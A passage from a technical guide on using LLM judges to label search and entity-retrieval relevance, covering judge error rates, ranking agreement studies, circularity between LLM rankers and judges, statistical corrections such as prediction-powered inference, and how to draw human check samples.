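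Using a score as a cutoff, such as training only on entities that the judge scores above 0.8, carries a milder form of the risk. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system with an LLM judge, warns that good agreement with people at one cutoff doesn't validate another. The same goes for a new model version, prompt or scale. After any of these changes, the team should again check a sample of the labels that pass the cutoff.

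### How wrong labels can still rank systems correctly

Suppose that the judge's error rates are the same for every search system. The share of a system's results that the judge accepts is then

accepted share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true precision

With Qwen's rates, this is 0.275 + 0.495 × true precision. A system with a true precision of 0.60 gets 0.572, and one with 0.50 gets 0.523. Both numbers are wrong, but the better system still scores higher. Given enough queries, any judge that does better than chance would put the two in the right order.

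However, the gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05. Random variation between queries doesn't shrink as much, so the team may need up to four times as many queries to be equally sure of the result. LLM labels are cheap enough to make that possible if the team has enough queries.

Adding queries doesn't remove the bias that arises when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose the weaker system often returns former office-holders, and the judge's specificity on its results is only 60%. The judge then accepts 58.5% of the weaker system's results and 57.2% of the better system's, so the weaker system ranks higher. A team should therefore compare the judge's error rates between systems, especially if the systems work in different ways.

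### Agreement at TREC 2024

The TREC 2024 evaluation with UMBRELA is now outdated as a test of models, but it still shows where the averaging works. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the system rankings from human labels with those from LLM labels, both over all 27 shared queries together and for each query separately.

| Metric | Tau over all 27 queries | Average tau for single queries |
|---|---|---|
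| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With a tau of 0.89, the two sets of labels rank about 5% of the system pairs in opposite order, and with a tau of 0.55, more than a fifth. With only nine queries, tau for the first metric averaged 0.77. A team that studies one query in detail, or a handful of difficult ones, therefore can't rely on the high overall agreement.

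Clarke and Dietz object that many of these comparisons were easy. Some runs were so poor that they would rank last under any sensible labels, and each one adds dozens of correctly ordered pairs. Among the 20 runs that ranked highest with human labels, tau was only 0.51, so about one pair in four was in the wrong order. The run that ranked first with LLM labels was fifth with human labels.

This matters because a team usually needs to know whether this month's version of its search engine is better than last month's, not whether a good engine beats a terrible one. But the 0.51 reflects more than the LLM's errors. The best runs were close together, there were only 27 queries, and a second group of human assessors would also have reordered some of the runs. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second set of human labels for these queries, so there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement the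 LLM caused.

### Which metrics survive the errors

In *NormasTCU*, published in August 2026, four experts and six LLM judges (three models with two prompts each) graded 812 pairs, each consisting of a query and a Brazilian legal document. The researchers used each set of grades to rank 15 search systems. The table uses Kendall's tau to compare rankings with the one from the experts' averaged grades. Recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result.

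| Metric | Six LLM judges | Four single experts |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |

The researchers consider two rankings practically equivalent when their tau reaches 0.9. Most of the LLM judges reached that threshold for nDCG and MRR, but none did for precision or recall. They therefore advise against using LLM labels with precision or recall at 10.

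Lenient grading affects some metrics more than others. The experts' averaged grades marked 299 of the 812 documents as at least partially relevant, while GPT-5 mini with the simpler prompt marked 597. Precision and recall are fully exposed to this leniency because they count a partially relevant document as much as a fully relevant one. nDCG gives partially relevant documents less weight, and MRR depends only on the position of the first hit.

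The systems were also very close on precision. By the reference labels, the best system found 88 relevant documents in the top ten results across all 46 queries, and the worst found 63. With fifteen systems within a range of 25 documents, changing a few labels can change their ranking. The result may therefore reflect this set of systems as much as the metric. At TREC 2024, recall over the first 100 results held up well.

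As the paper also notes, LLM labels sometimes reproduced the reference ranking better than a single expert's labels did. But the lowest human figures, including the 0.16, come from two experts who left 87 and 99 documents ungraded. The two who graded all but seven documents had a tau of 0.85 to 0.94 on every metric and matched or beat the best LLM judge on nDCG and recall, although they had an advantage because the reference includes their own grades.

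Judges with more accurate labels didn't always rank systems more accurately. DeepSeek V3.2 with the simpler prompt had the smallest average error of the six judges but the lowest tau on nDCG (0.81). The Brazilian model Sabiazinho 4, when asked for a reason first, had the largest average error but a tau of 0.92. An error that affects all systems equally doesn't change their ranking, so a team that wants to compare systems should choose its judge by how accurately it ranks them as well as by kappa.

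Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, repeated part of the test in October 2026 with Jev, a model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.93 for nDCG at 10 and MRR, on the same legal documents and on a second collection of legislative proposals. They didn't test precision or recall.

These results all concern documents. For entities, the number of relevant items per query is probably the best guide to how much label errors matter. The mayor query has one answer, so with correct labels precision at 10 can't exceed 0.1 if only grade 2 counts. Wrongly labelling one other entity in the top 10 as relevant would double a perfect system's score. MRR suits such queries better, although it depends entirely on the first entity labelled relevant. Scores for a query with 36 relevant entities, the average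 in DBpedia-Entity v2, should be less sensitive to any single label.

### Filling the gaps in human labels

A team can have an LLM label a new system's unlabelled entities instead of counting them as irrelevant. But then people judge the older systems, while a more lenient LLM judges part of the new one. Suppose that five of the new system's first ten results have no label and that all five are irrelevant. A judge with Qwen's specificity would label 1.4 of them relevant on average, which would raise the new system's score but not the older systems' scores.

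Abbasiantaeb and colleagues treated each of the 28 systems in their collection in turn as new, deleted the labels for passages that only it had found, and had an LLM fill the gaps. When GPT-3.5 filled them, the more of a system's first ten results had lacked labels, the further the system moved from its correct place in the ranking. They therefore advise having the LLM relabel the whole pool when a system has many gaps, so that the same bias affects every system.

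With Llama, the size of the gaps in the human labels made no visible difference. The paper is unclear about which version of Llama it used. It describes a zero-shot model in one place but attributes the result to higher agreement with human labels, and only versions trained on part of the collection's own labels agreed with them more than GPT-3.5 did. If it used one of those versions, the lesson is that a judge should be trained on the existing human labels before it fills the gaps.

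Soboroff describes work from 2007 in which researchers trained a classifier on the labels people had given for a query, then used it on unlabelled documents. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) returns to this approach, training a separate judging model for each query. Such a model learns how strictly the assessor applied the definition of relevance, which a general prompt can convey only roughly. Because it needs enough human labels for every query, it is better for extending an old collection than for starting a new one.

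After relabelling the whole pool, a team still needs the human labels to estimate and correct the judge's average error.

### The circularity dispute

Search systems now use LLMs to rank results, and an LLM judge that uses the same model as one of these systems will tend to label that system's results relevant. This is the most serious objection to LLM judges, and it would remain even if their labels became more accurate. Faggioli and colleagues raised it in 2023, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it rules out LLM judging.

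Soboroff argues that ranking and judging are the same task, since both predict which items are relevant. No system can therefore score higher than one that reproduces the judge's labels exactly. Suppose that a judge's knowledge ends in 2020, its records lack dates, and it gives Müller a 2 and Wegner a 0. A newer system that correctly puts Wegner first will score lower than an older one that puts Müller first. Soboroff adds that if the judge were better than every search system, developers would use it as the search system.

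Soboroff accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too, and that human assessors make mistakes. But people are the ones who will use the search engine, so a system that disagrees with them is usually wrong, whereas one that disagrees with an older LLM may have improved on it.

Soboroff also names an exception: a judge can measure systems fairly if it has more information about relevance than they do. This may apply to entities more often than to passages, though that is an inference. A search engine has to choose among millions of records in a fraction of a second, often from names and short descriptions. The judge can read one complete record, including dates, along with a written account of what the searcher wants. The judge loses this advantage if the search engine uses the same model and the same fields to reorder its top results.

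Clarke and Dietz tested what happens when a run is designed to exploit automatic evaluation. For TREC 2024, a team collected passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by the model's preferences. The resulting run placed 5th with LLM labels and 28th with human labels.

They also simulated a future in which everyone does something similar, by reordering every system's results according to UMBRELA's labels. The systems improved when measured with human labels, but UMBRELA's labels became unreliable for comparing them. Tau between the human and LLM rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

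The rank correlation of −0.40 is weaker evidence than it looks, since five systems form only ten pairs, and seven of those were in the wrong order. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it used the same labels for both ranking and judging. The inflated scores are stronger evidence. When twelve systems all have nearly perfect scores, the labels are of little use for comparing them.

Balog and colleagues tested for the bias in a setting with less extreme overlap. They had several models reorder the same keyword-search results for TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings from the human labels, including a perfect one and several with deliberate errors. Gemini models then judged the results in all of these rankings. The table shows nDCG over the first ten results for the 2019 queries.

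| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Same, with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a smaller trained ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Both oracles beat every LLM ranker under human labels but lost to all of them under Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

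The comparison with the oracles can't quite prove that. The perfect ranking is perfect only by the labels that produced it, and a second human assessor would also have given it a lower score. Some of the passages the LLM rankers put first may also have been better than their human labels suggest, as Benescu and de Jong argue about the same 2019 collection. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed new labels from another human assessor.

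A smaller result in the same study avoids this problem because it compares two LLM rankers. With human labels on the 2020 queries, a ranker based on the open model FLAN-UL2 scored 0.718, slightly above the 0.699 of one based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the order reversed, and the FLAN-UL2 ranker scored 0.917 to the Gemini ranker's 0.933. The Gemini ranker's lead was statistically significant in both years with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, while the human labels showed no significant difference in either year.

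*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* found the same pattern when eight ranking models from three families also served as judges. The judges rated their own ranker highest, then others from the same family, then the rest. Switching to a larger or smaller version of the same model is therefore not enough to make a judge independent.

The bias doesn't seem to extend to text that an LLM has written. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the new versions no higher than the originals. If that holds for entities, having an LLM write the descriptions in a team's records won't automatically raise the records' grades, though a description that repeats likely search terms still could.

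### How supporters of LLM judging answer

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the TREC 2024 results that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing systems over a set of queries. They collected the queries shortly before the evaluation, so GPT-4o couldn't have learned the labels in training. Soboroff, who also wrote an article against the practice, is a co-author of the paper, which says that it lets the data settle the question.

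The high agreement can't settle the argument about future systems, though, because few of the TREC 2024 systems included an LLM judge, according to Clarke and Dietz, and such systems are becoming more common. Faggioli and colleagues found a tau of 0.86 on an earlier collection and still advised against abandoning human assessors.

Others accept the risk and try to limit it, as Bing does with weekly human checks. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which evaluates written reports rather than search results, found that a judge held up in a test for circularity when it had to tie its assessment to source documents and came from a different model family than the system it judged. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* agrees with the critics that judging is a form of ranking, but for that reason builds judges from existing ranking models. These judges matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of the comparisons,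 although they were biased toward ranking models of their own kind.

Balog and colleagues argue that the goal should be to make better use of assessors' limited time. They don't want to ban LLM judges, but they argue that replacing assessors altogether is out of reach.

The two sides disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. An LLM judge is fairly safe to use for discarding weak systems, or for comparing two versions of a search engine that contain no LLM. It is least trustworthy when the systems are close, when one of them uses a model related to the judge, or when one was trained on the judge's labels. In those cases, people should label the results on which the systems differ most.

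A team that trains its entity search on LLM labels can check for circularity by keeping a few dozen human-labeled queries out of training and scoring every new version on them twice, once with the human labels and once with the LLM's. If the score on the LLM's labels keeps rising while the score on the human labels stays level, the system is learning to match the LLM's labels without getting better at finding relevant entities.

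## Correcting the judge's totals with a small human sample

On DBpedia-Entity v2, Qwen labelled 44% of the query-entity pairs relevant, while people labelled 34%. Running Qwen on more pairs would make the 44% more precise but no closer to 34%. A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate the gap and remove it from the total. These corrections don't change the individual labels, so they help with measuring a search system but don't improve a training set.

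### Using sensitivity and specificity

The share of results that a judge accepts depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the true share, by the formula given earlier for comparing systems. Solving that formula for the true share gives the first correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The counts rebuilt earlier from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Entity Retrieval* give Qwen a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 72.5% with abstracts. The formula corrects Qwen's observed share of 44.4% to (0.444 + 0.725 − 1) / (0.773 + 0.725 − 1), or about 34%. This matches the human share exactly only because both rates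 come from the same labels as the total.

The denominator is about 0.5, so the formula roughly doubles any error in the observed share. It can also give impossible values. If Qwen accepted only 25% of a new set of results, the corrected share would be −5%, which Lee and colleagues would set to 0.

A change in the rates is a more serious problem. Suppose that Qwen's specificity drops to 60%, as in the earlier example, because a new search system returns more look-alikes such as former office-holders. If the true share is still 34%, Qwen accepts 53% of the results, and the formula with the old rates corrects this only to 50%. This figure looks more trustworthy than the raw one but is almost as far from the true share.

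### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = LLM's share on the large set + average of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

Suppose people check 200 random pairs from DBpedia-Entity v2, and the sample closely resembles the collection. Qwen would miss about 15 relevant entities and wrongly accept about 36 irrelevant ones. It would therefore overstate the share of relevant pairs by (36 − 15) / 200, or 10.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from Qwen's 44.4% gives a corrected share of 33.9%.

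A real sample would differ by chance, so the result has a standard error. With a very large LLM-labelled set, nearly all of it comes from the 200 checked pairs:

variance = (share of pairs on which the labels differ − (human share − LLM share)²) / number of checked pairs

The variance of the corrected estimate is (0.259 − 0.011) / 200, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. If the team ignored Qwen and reported the share of relevant pairs among the 200, the variance would be 0.339 × 0.661 / 200, and the standard error would be 3.3 points. The plain correction removes the bias, but with a judge this weak it is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge's labels.

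A tuned version, known as PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight:

corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (LLM's share on the large set − LLM's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. If Qwen judges 48% of the sample relevant but only 44% of the full set, the sample probably contains too many relevant pairs. A weight of 0.45 then lowers the estimate from the human labels by 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 percentage points.

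*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. When the LLM-labelled set is very large, this weight is the probability that an entity is relevant if the judge accepts it, minus the probability that it is relevant if the judge rejects it. For Qwen these are 59% and 14%, so the weight is about 0.45. With this weight, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between human and LLM labels. Qwen's r² is 0.22, so the variance is 22% lower than with human labels alone.

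The table compares the methods for the same 200 checked pairs. The last column shows how many human labels would be equally precise on their own.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.2 points | 58 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3.5 points | 181 |
| Human labels alone | 3.3 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.9 points | 258 |

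Chen and colleagues prove that the plain correction has a lower variance than the one based on sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes large samples. In a small sample, estimating the weight adds some error.

The tuned version saves only 58 labels, which would cost about 4 dollars at the crowd workers' rate for DBpedia-Entity v2. The same saving would be worth far more for drugs or industrial parts that only a specialist can judge. A better judge would also save more labels. If its sensitivity and specificity were 90% each, 200 checked pairs would give an estimate as precise as about 518 checked pairs without the judge.

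Both corrections do worse when relevant entities are rare. If only 5% of pairs were relevant and Qwen's error rates stayed the same, 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The plain correction would raise it to 3.2 points, and the tuned one would leave it almost unchanged. The condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that the correction based on sensitivity and specificity would beat human labels alone only if the judge scored above about 96% on both rates when 5% of pairs are relevant, or about 86% when a third are.

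A weak judge also added little in real comparisons of chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge, along with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned correction and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so even the tuned correction seems to have gained nothing. The uncorrected judge did worse still, because in several cases its narrow intervals never contained the true value.

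### Reusing an old human sample

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to use last year's sample to correct this year's total. The table applies the 200 labels from above to two new situations, again without chance errors. In the first, the new system returns more look-alikes. In the second, only 5% of its results are relevant, but Qwen's error rates haven't changed.

| | More look-alikes | Fewer relevant entities |
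|---|---|---|
| True share | 34% | 5% |
| Judge alone | 53% | 30% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 5% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 42% | 20% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 38% | 27% |

The tuned version comes closest in the first case only because it relies heavily on the old human share, which happens to still be correct. In the second case that share is wrong, and the tuned version does almost as badly as the judge alone.

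Lee and colleagues prefer the correction based on sensitivity and specificity because it handles the second case correctly. But it requires the judge's error rates to stay constant when the share of relevant items changes, which seems unlikely for entities. A result list with fewer relevant entities usually has different irrelevant ones too, and these may be easier or harder for the judge to reject. A fresh random sample from the new results removes the problem for all three methods.

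### When one sample has to serve two systems

Reused error rates are especially risky when a team compares two systems. In the first case above, the old and new systems are equally good, but Qwen's raw labels put the new one 8 points ahead. Correcting both systems' scores with the reused rates increases this false lead to almost 17 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two LLM judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was correct more often, by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The tuned prediction-powered method, with a separate human sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead,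 but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

The judge's error rates differed between systems, which was a warning against using shared rates. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each system, along with the difference between the systems and its confidence interval. This check can miss a problem, as it did on mathematics questions, where the differences were small enough to be chance but the shared rates still produced a false lead between two nearly equal models.

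For entity search, people need to label results from both systems. Even then, a small sample can miss a real difference in the judge's errors. With 200 labelled pairs from each system, a fall in the judge's specificity from 72.5% to 60% would be about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to notice.

### Why the query should be the unit

The standard errors above assume that the checked pairs are independent, but pairs from the same query usually aren't. If the judge takes "Berlin" to mean the town in New Hampshire, it may mislabel every entity for the mayor query. Some queries also have dozens of relevant entities and others only one, so two pairs from one query are more alike than two from different queries.

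Suppose the 200 pairs come from 20 queries, ten pairs each, and human labels within a query have a correlation of just 0.1. The 200 labels would then be worth about 105 independent ones. The standard error of the human labels alone would rise from 3.3 to 4.6 points, but a program that treats the pairs as independent would still report 3.3.

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, avoid this by making each query one observation. They compute a score for the query, such as precision or discounted cumulative gain, once from human labels and once from LLM labels:

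corrected score = mean LLM score over all queries + mean of (human score − LLM score) over the checked queries

standard error = √(variance of the differences / checked queries + variance of the LLM scores / all queries)

The method now assumes only that the queries are independent, and it works for metrics that depend on an entity's position in the list. But people have to label every result that counts towards a query's score. Fifty queries with ten results each need 500 labels and provide only 50 observations.

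This correction gives one interval for the average over all queries and doesn't identify the queries on which the judge is unreliable. To identify them, Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a second method, conformal risk control, which gives a range for each query. It puts an optimistic and a pessimistic value around each LLM label, depending on the model's confidence, and uses the human labels to set how far apart these values must be. Judges are often as confident when wrong as when right, so the ranges could be wide for entities.

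### PRECISE on product search

The closest published case to entity search comes from an Amazon shopping app in India. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used the tuned correction to decide whether an LLM should rewrite customers' queries, many of which mix Hindi and English. The study sampled 8,500 queries of medium popularity. Experts labelled the top four products for 100 of them, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judged the rest. The table gives precision at 4 for the existing search engine.

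| | Partial matches irrelevant | Partial matches relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-labelled queries | 61.1% | 93.0% |
| Claude alone | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Corrected | 55.3% | 89.5% |

Claude counted more entities as relevant than the human judges did under the strict definition, and fewer under the loose one. Its figure is the same in both columns because it had only one prompt, which told it to count partial matches as relevant. Changing the human definition moved the corrected estimate by 34 points, far more than any statistical refinement could. The paper adds a random baseline to these figures to hide the real ones, so their absolute values mean little outside this comparison.

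The corrected estimates are lower than the human figures in both columns. The formula implies that Claude scored the 100 checked queries higher than the others, so the sample was probably a little too easy. Adjusting for this is useful, but nobody knows the true precision over all 8,500 queries, so this case can't show whether the corrected figure is closer to it than the human figure is.

Divekar and Majumder compared two ways of rewriting queries. Version 1 translated them and fixed errors, while version 2 also preserved Indian clothing terms such as "kurti". These are the corrected estimates of precision at *k*:

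| | Strict, k = 1 | Strict, k = 2 | Strict, k = 4 | Loose, k = 1 | Loose, k = 2 | Loose, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing search | 55.1% | 54.6% | 55.3% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| Version 1 | 59.5% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Version 2 | 59.7% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

Both versions beat the existing search in every column, but the corrected estimates could not have shown which version was better. The two are never more than 0.9 points apart, and each is ahead in three of the six columns. The paper claims that the method correctly predicted that version 1 would beat version 2, as it did in a live test, where sales rose by 4.07% with version 1 and 1.74% with version 2. Yet the paper says elsewhere that version 2 "initially appeared superior in offline analysis".

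Divekar (2026) repeats the claim in a later summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, and adds that the judge alone couldn't distinguish the variants. Yet Claude's uncorrected labels also put both versions about two points above the existing search. Divekar also refers to 100 human labels, but there were 100 queries with four results each.

Divekar and Majumder tested how precise the method's estimates are on ESCI, a public set of human-labelled product searches, after dropping the ambiguous middle grades. With only 30 human-labelled queries, the estimate of precision at 4 had a standard error of 4.45 points. One table shows that adding Claude's labels for 60,000 more queries lowered it to 3.50 points, about what 49 human-labelled queries alone would give. Another table gives 4.45 for the same set-up, which would mean no gain. That figure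 may be a copying mistake, since it equals the human-only one, but the figures for a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, also disagree (3.86 and 4.80).

The more consistent finding is that the LLM doesn't need to label a huge set. The standard error was 3.45 points with 300 extra queries and 3.67 with 3,000, a difference that could be chance. The theory also predicts little added benefit from a very large set. In the Qwen example, 200 checked pairs are worth about 251 if the LLM labels ten times as many pairs, 257 if it labels a hundred times as many, and at most 258 however many it labels.

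### Calibrating the judge's probabilities

A judge that reports how likely an entity is to be relevant gives the correction more information than one that answers only yes or no. Divekar and Majumder had Claude state its confidence using one of six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain", and converted these to numbers from 0.5 to 1. For products Claude called irrelevant, they subtracted the number from 1 to get the probability of relevance. Averaging these probabilities over the top four results gives an expected precision at 4. The paper also describes a longer calculation over all 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, which gives the same answer for precision.

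The judge's raw probabilities are often wrong, so the researchers calibrated them with isotonic regression. This replaces each score with the share of items near that score that people called relevant, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower share. If people called only 60% of the products scored at 0.9 relevant, then 0.9 becomes 0.6. The researchers report that calibration lowered the variance even with 30 labelled queries.

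A judge that gives grades can be calibrated more simply, by replacing each grade with the average human label for it. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this gives a more precise estimate than a single weight when the human averages don't rise evenly with the grades. That could easily happen with entities. For example, if people accept 10% of the entities graded 0, 30% of those graded 1 and 85% of those graded 2, the step from 1 to 2 matters much more than the step from 0 to 1.

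The human sample already removes the bias, so calibration isn't needed for that. Calibrating on the same labels used for the correction can add bias, because the judge will then look more accurate on the sample than on the rest of the data. To avoid this, the team can split the sample into five parts, calibrate on four, apply the result to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

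### Drawing the sample

The following procedure combines advice from these papers and from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Nobody seems to have tested the procedure on entity search.

1. Decide what to estimate, for example precision at 10 for two systems over last month's queries, with grades 1 and 2 counting as relevant.
2. Finish the prompt on other data. If the team adjusts the prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes on the sample, the correction will underestimate those mistakes.
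3. Draw queries at random from the ones in the evaluation. Choosing the easiest, the most popular or the ones with complaints would bias the result.
4. For each query drawn, have people label the top results of every system, without seeing the LLM's label or which system returned the entity.
5. Compute the human and LLM scores for each query and apply the tuned correction. For a comparison, correct the difference between the two systems' scores on the same queries.
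6. Report the raw score, the corrected score and its interval, the numbers of queries and labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the exact model and prompt.

Some teams will want extra labels for rare but important queries, such as those about drug safety. They can sample more of these queries as long as they sample at random within each group, estimate each group separately, and weight each group's estimate by its share of all queries when combining them.

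The correction is still needed when kappa is high. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on raw labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a false difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading, because the correction then treats the judge as flawless. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the sample, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

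### How many labels to collect

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and considers fewer than 15 unusable. These are minimums for the statistics to work, and 30 labels are rarely enough for a useful estimate. In the Qwen example, the 95% interval with 30 labels would extend about 15 points either way.

The table shows roughly how many independent pairs are needed for narrower intervals when 34% of pairs are relevant and the LLM labels a very large set.

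| 95% interval | Human labels alone | Tuned, with Qwen's error rates | Tuned, with 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 86 | 67 | 33 |
| ±5 points | 344 | 267 | 133 |
| ±3 points | 956 | 741 | 369 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. More are needed if several pairs come from each query, so a pilot of about 30 queries is a better guide than the table. The team computes the difference between the human and LLM scores for each query, then puts the variance of these differences into the formula from Oosterhuis and colleagues to find how many queries it needs.

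The pilot also shows whether the judge is worth using. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that r² should be at least 0.4, which makes each human label as useful as about one and a half labels without the judge. By the same rule, a judge with an r² below 0.2 isn't worth using. Qwen's r² of 0.22 on DBpedia-Entity v2 is barely above that lower threshold. A team with such a judge should improve it or use the human labels alone.

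### When to repeat the check

What the team has to redo depends on what changed.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing human-labelled pairs |
| New facts in the knowledge base | Relabel the sampled pairs whose records changed, and run the judge on them again |
| New search system | Keep the sampled queries, and have people label the entities that only the new system returns |
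| New kinds of query | Draw a new random sample of queries |

Switching to a new model takes the least work because the human labels remain valid, unless the team has also used them to choose between prompts. Changes to the knowledge base are easy to overlook because human labels, such as the 2 for Kai Wegner, can go out of date while the judge and the search system stay the same.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Running the judge again on the same few hundred pairs each month can reveal this without new human labels, since an unusual number of changed labels suggests that the model has changed. A small new human sample is less sensitive. With 100 new pairs a month and an agreement rate of about 74%, the rate would have to change by about 12 points between two months before the team could rule out chance.

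### How Allegro labels and checks its data

The Polish online marketplace Allegro described its human labelling process in *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (August 2026). About 30 experts worked on more than 380,000 labels for products in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian. Two annotators labelled each query-product pair independently, and a third expert settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, rose between the 2023 and 2024 rounds as the guidelines became more detailed. Allegro based its LLM prompt on the same guidelines.

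Allegro publishes the precision and recall of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for each label on one set of human-labelled products. The judge's totals in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Label | People | Judge | Share of the human labels that the judge matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 10,413 | about 10,190 | 93% |
| Highly substitutable | 607 | about 670 | 54% |
| Substitutable | 387 | about 410 | 34% |
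| Complementary | 719 | about 660 | 80% |
| Irrelevant | 480 | about 400 | 48% |
| Hard to say | 43 | about 310 | 100% |

The judge correctly labelled only a third of the substitutable products, yet its total for that label is 6% too high, because it wrongly applied the label about as often as it missed a substitutable product. It correctly labelled every "hard to say" case, but its total for that label is about seven times too high. The judge's total for a label and its accuracy on individual products therefore need separate checks.

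Accuracy is a poor measure here because exact products make up 82% of this set. One model that Allegro rejected, PLLuM 8B, had an accuracy of 84% on the Polish data but a weighted kappa of only 0.17. Allegro also rejected models whose output its program often couldn't read, including one that had a weighted kappa of 0.70 but gave unreadable answers about 5% of the time.

When Allegro considered moving from Gemini to a model on its own servers, it tested the candidates against the human labels again, separately for each language. The best one, Gemma 4 26B, cut costs by about 60% and had a weighted kappa of 0.69 on Polish, compared with 0.67 for Gemini. But it was worse on the other three languages, for example 0.52 against 0.58 on Czech, which a test on Polish alone would not have shown.

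Allegro uses the judge's labels to compute nDCG every day and doesn't mention correcting the scores. The 380,000 labels would be a poor sample for correcting them, because the team has used such data to choose its prompt and models, and because products and queries have changed since. A few hundred newly labelled queries, drawn at random from current searches in each language, would be enough to start.
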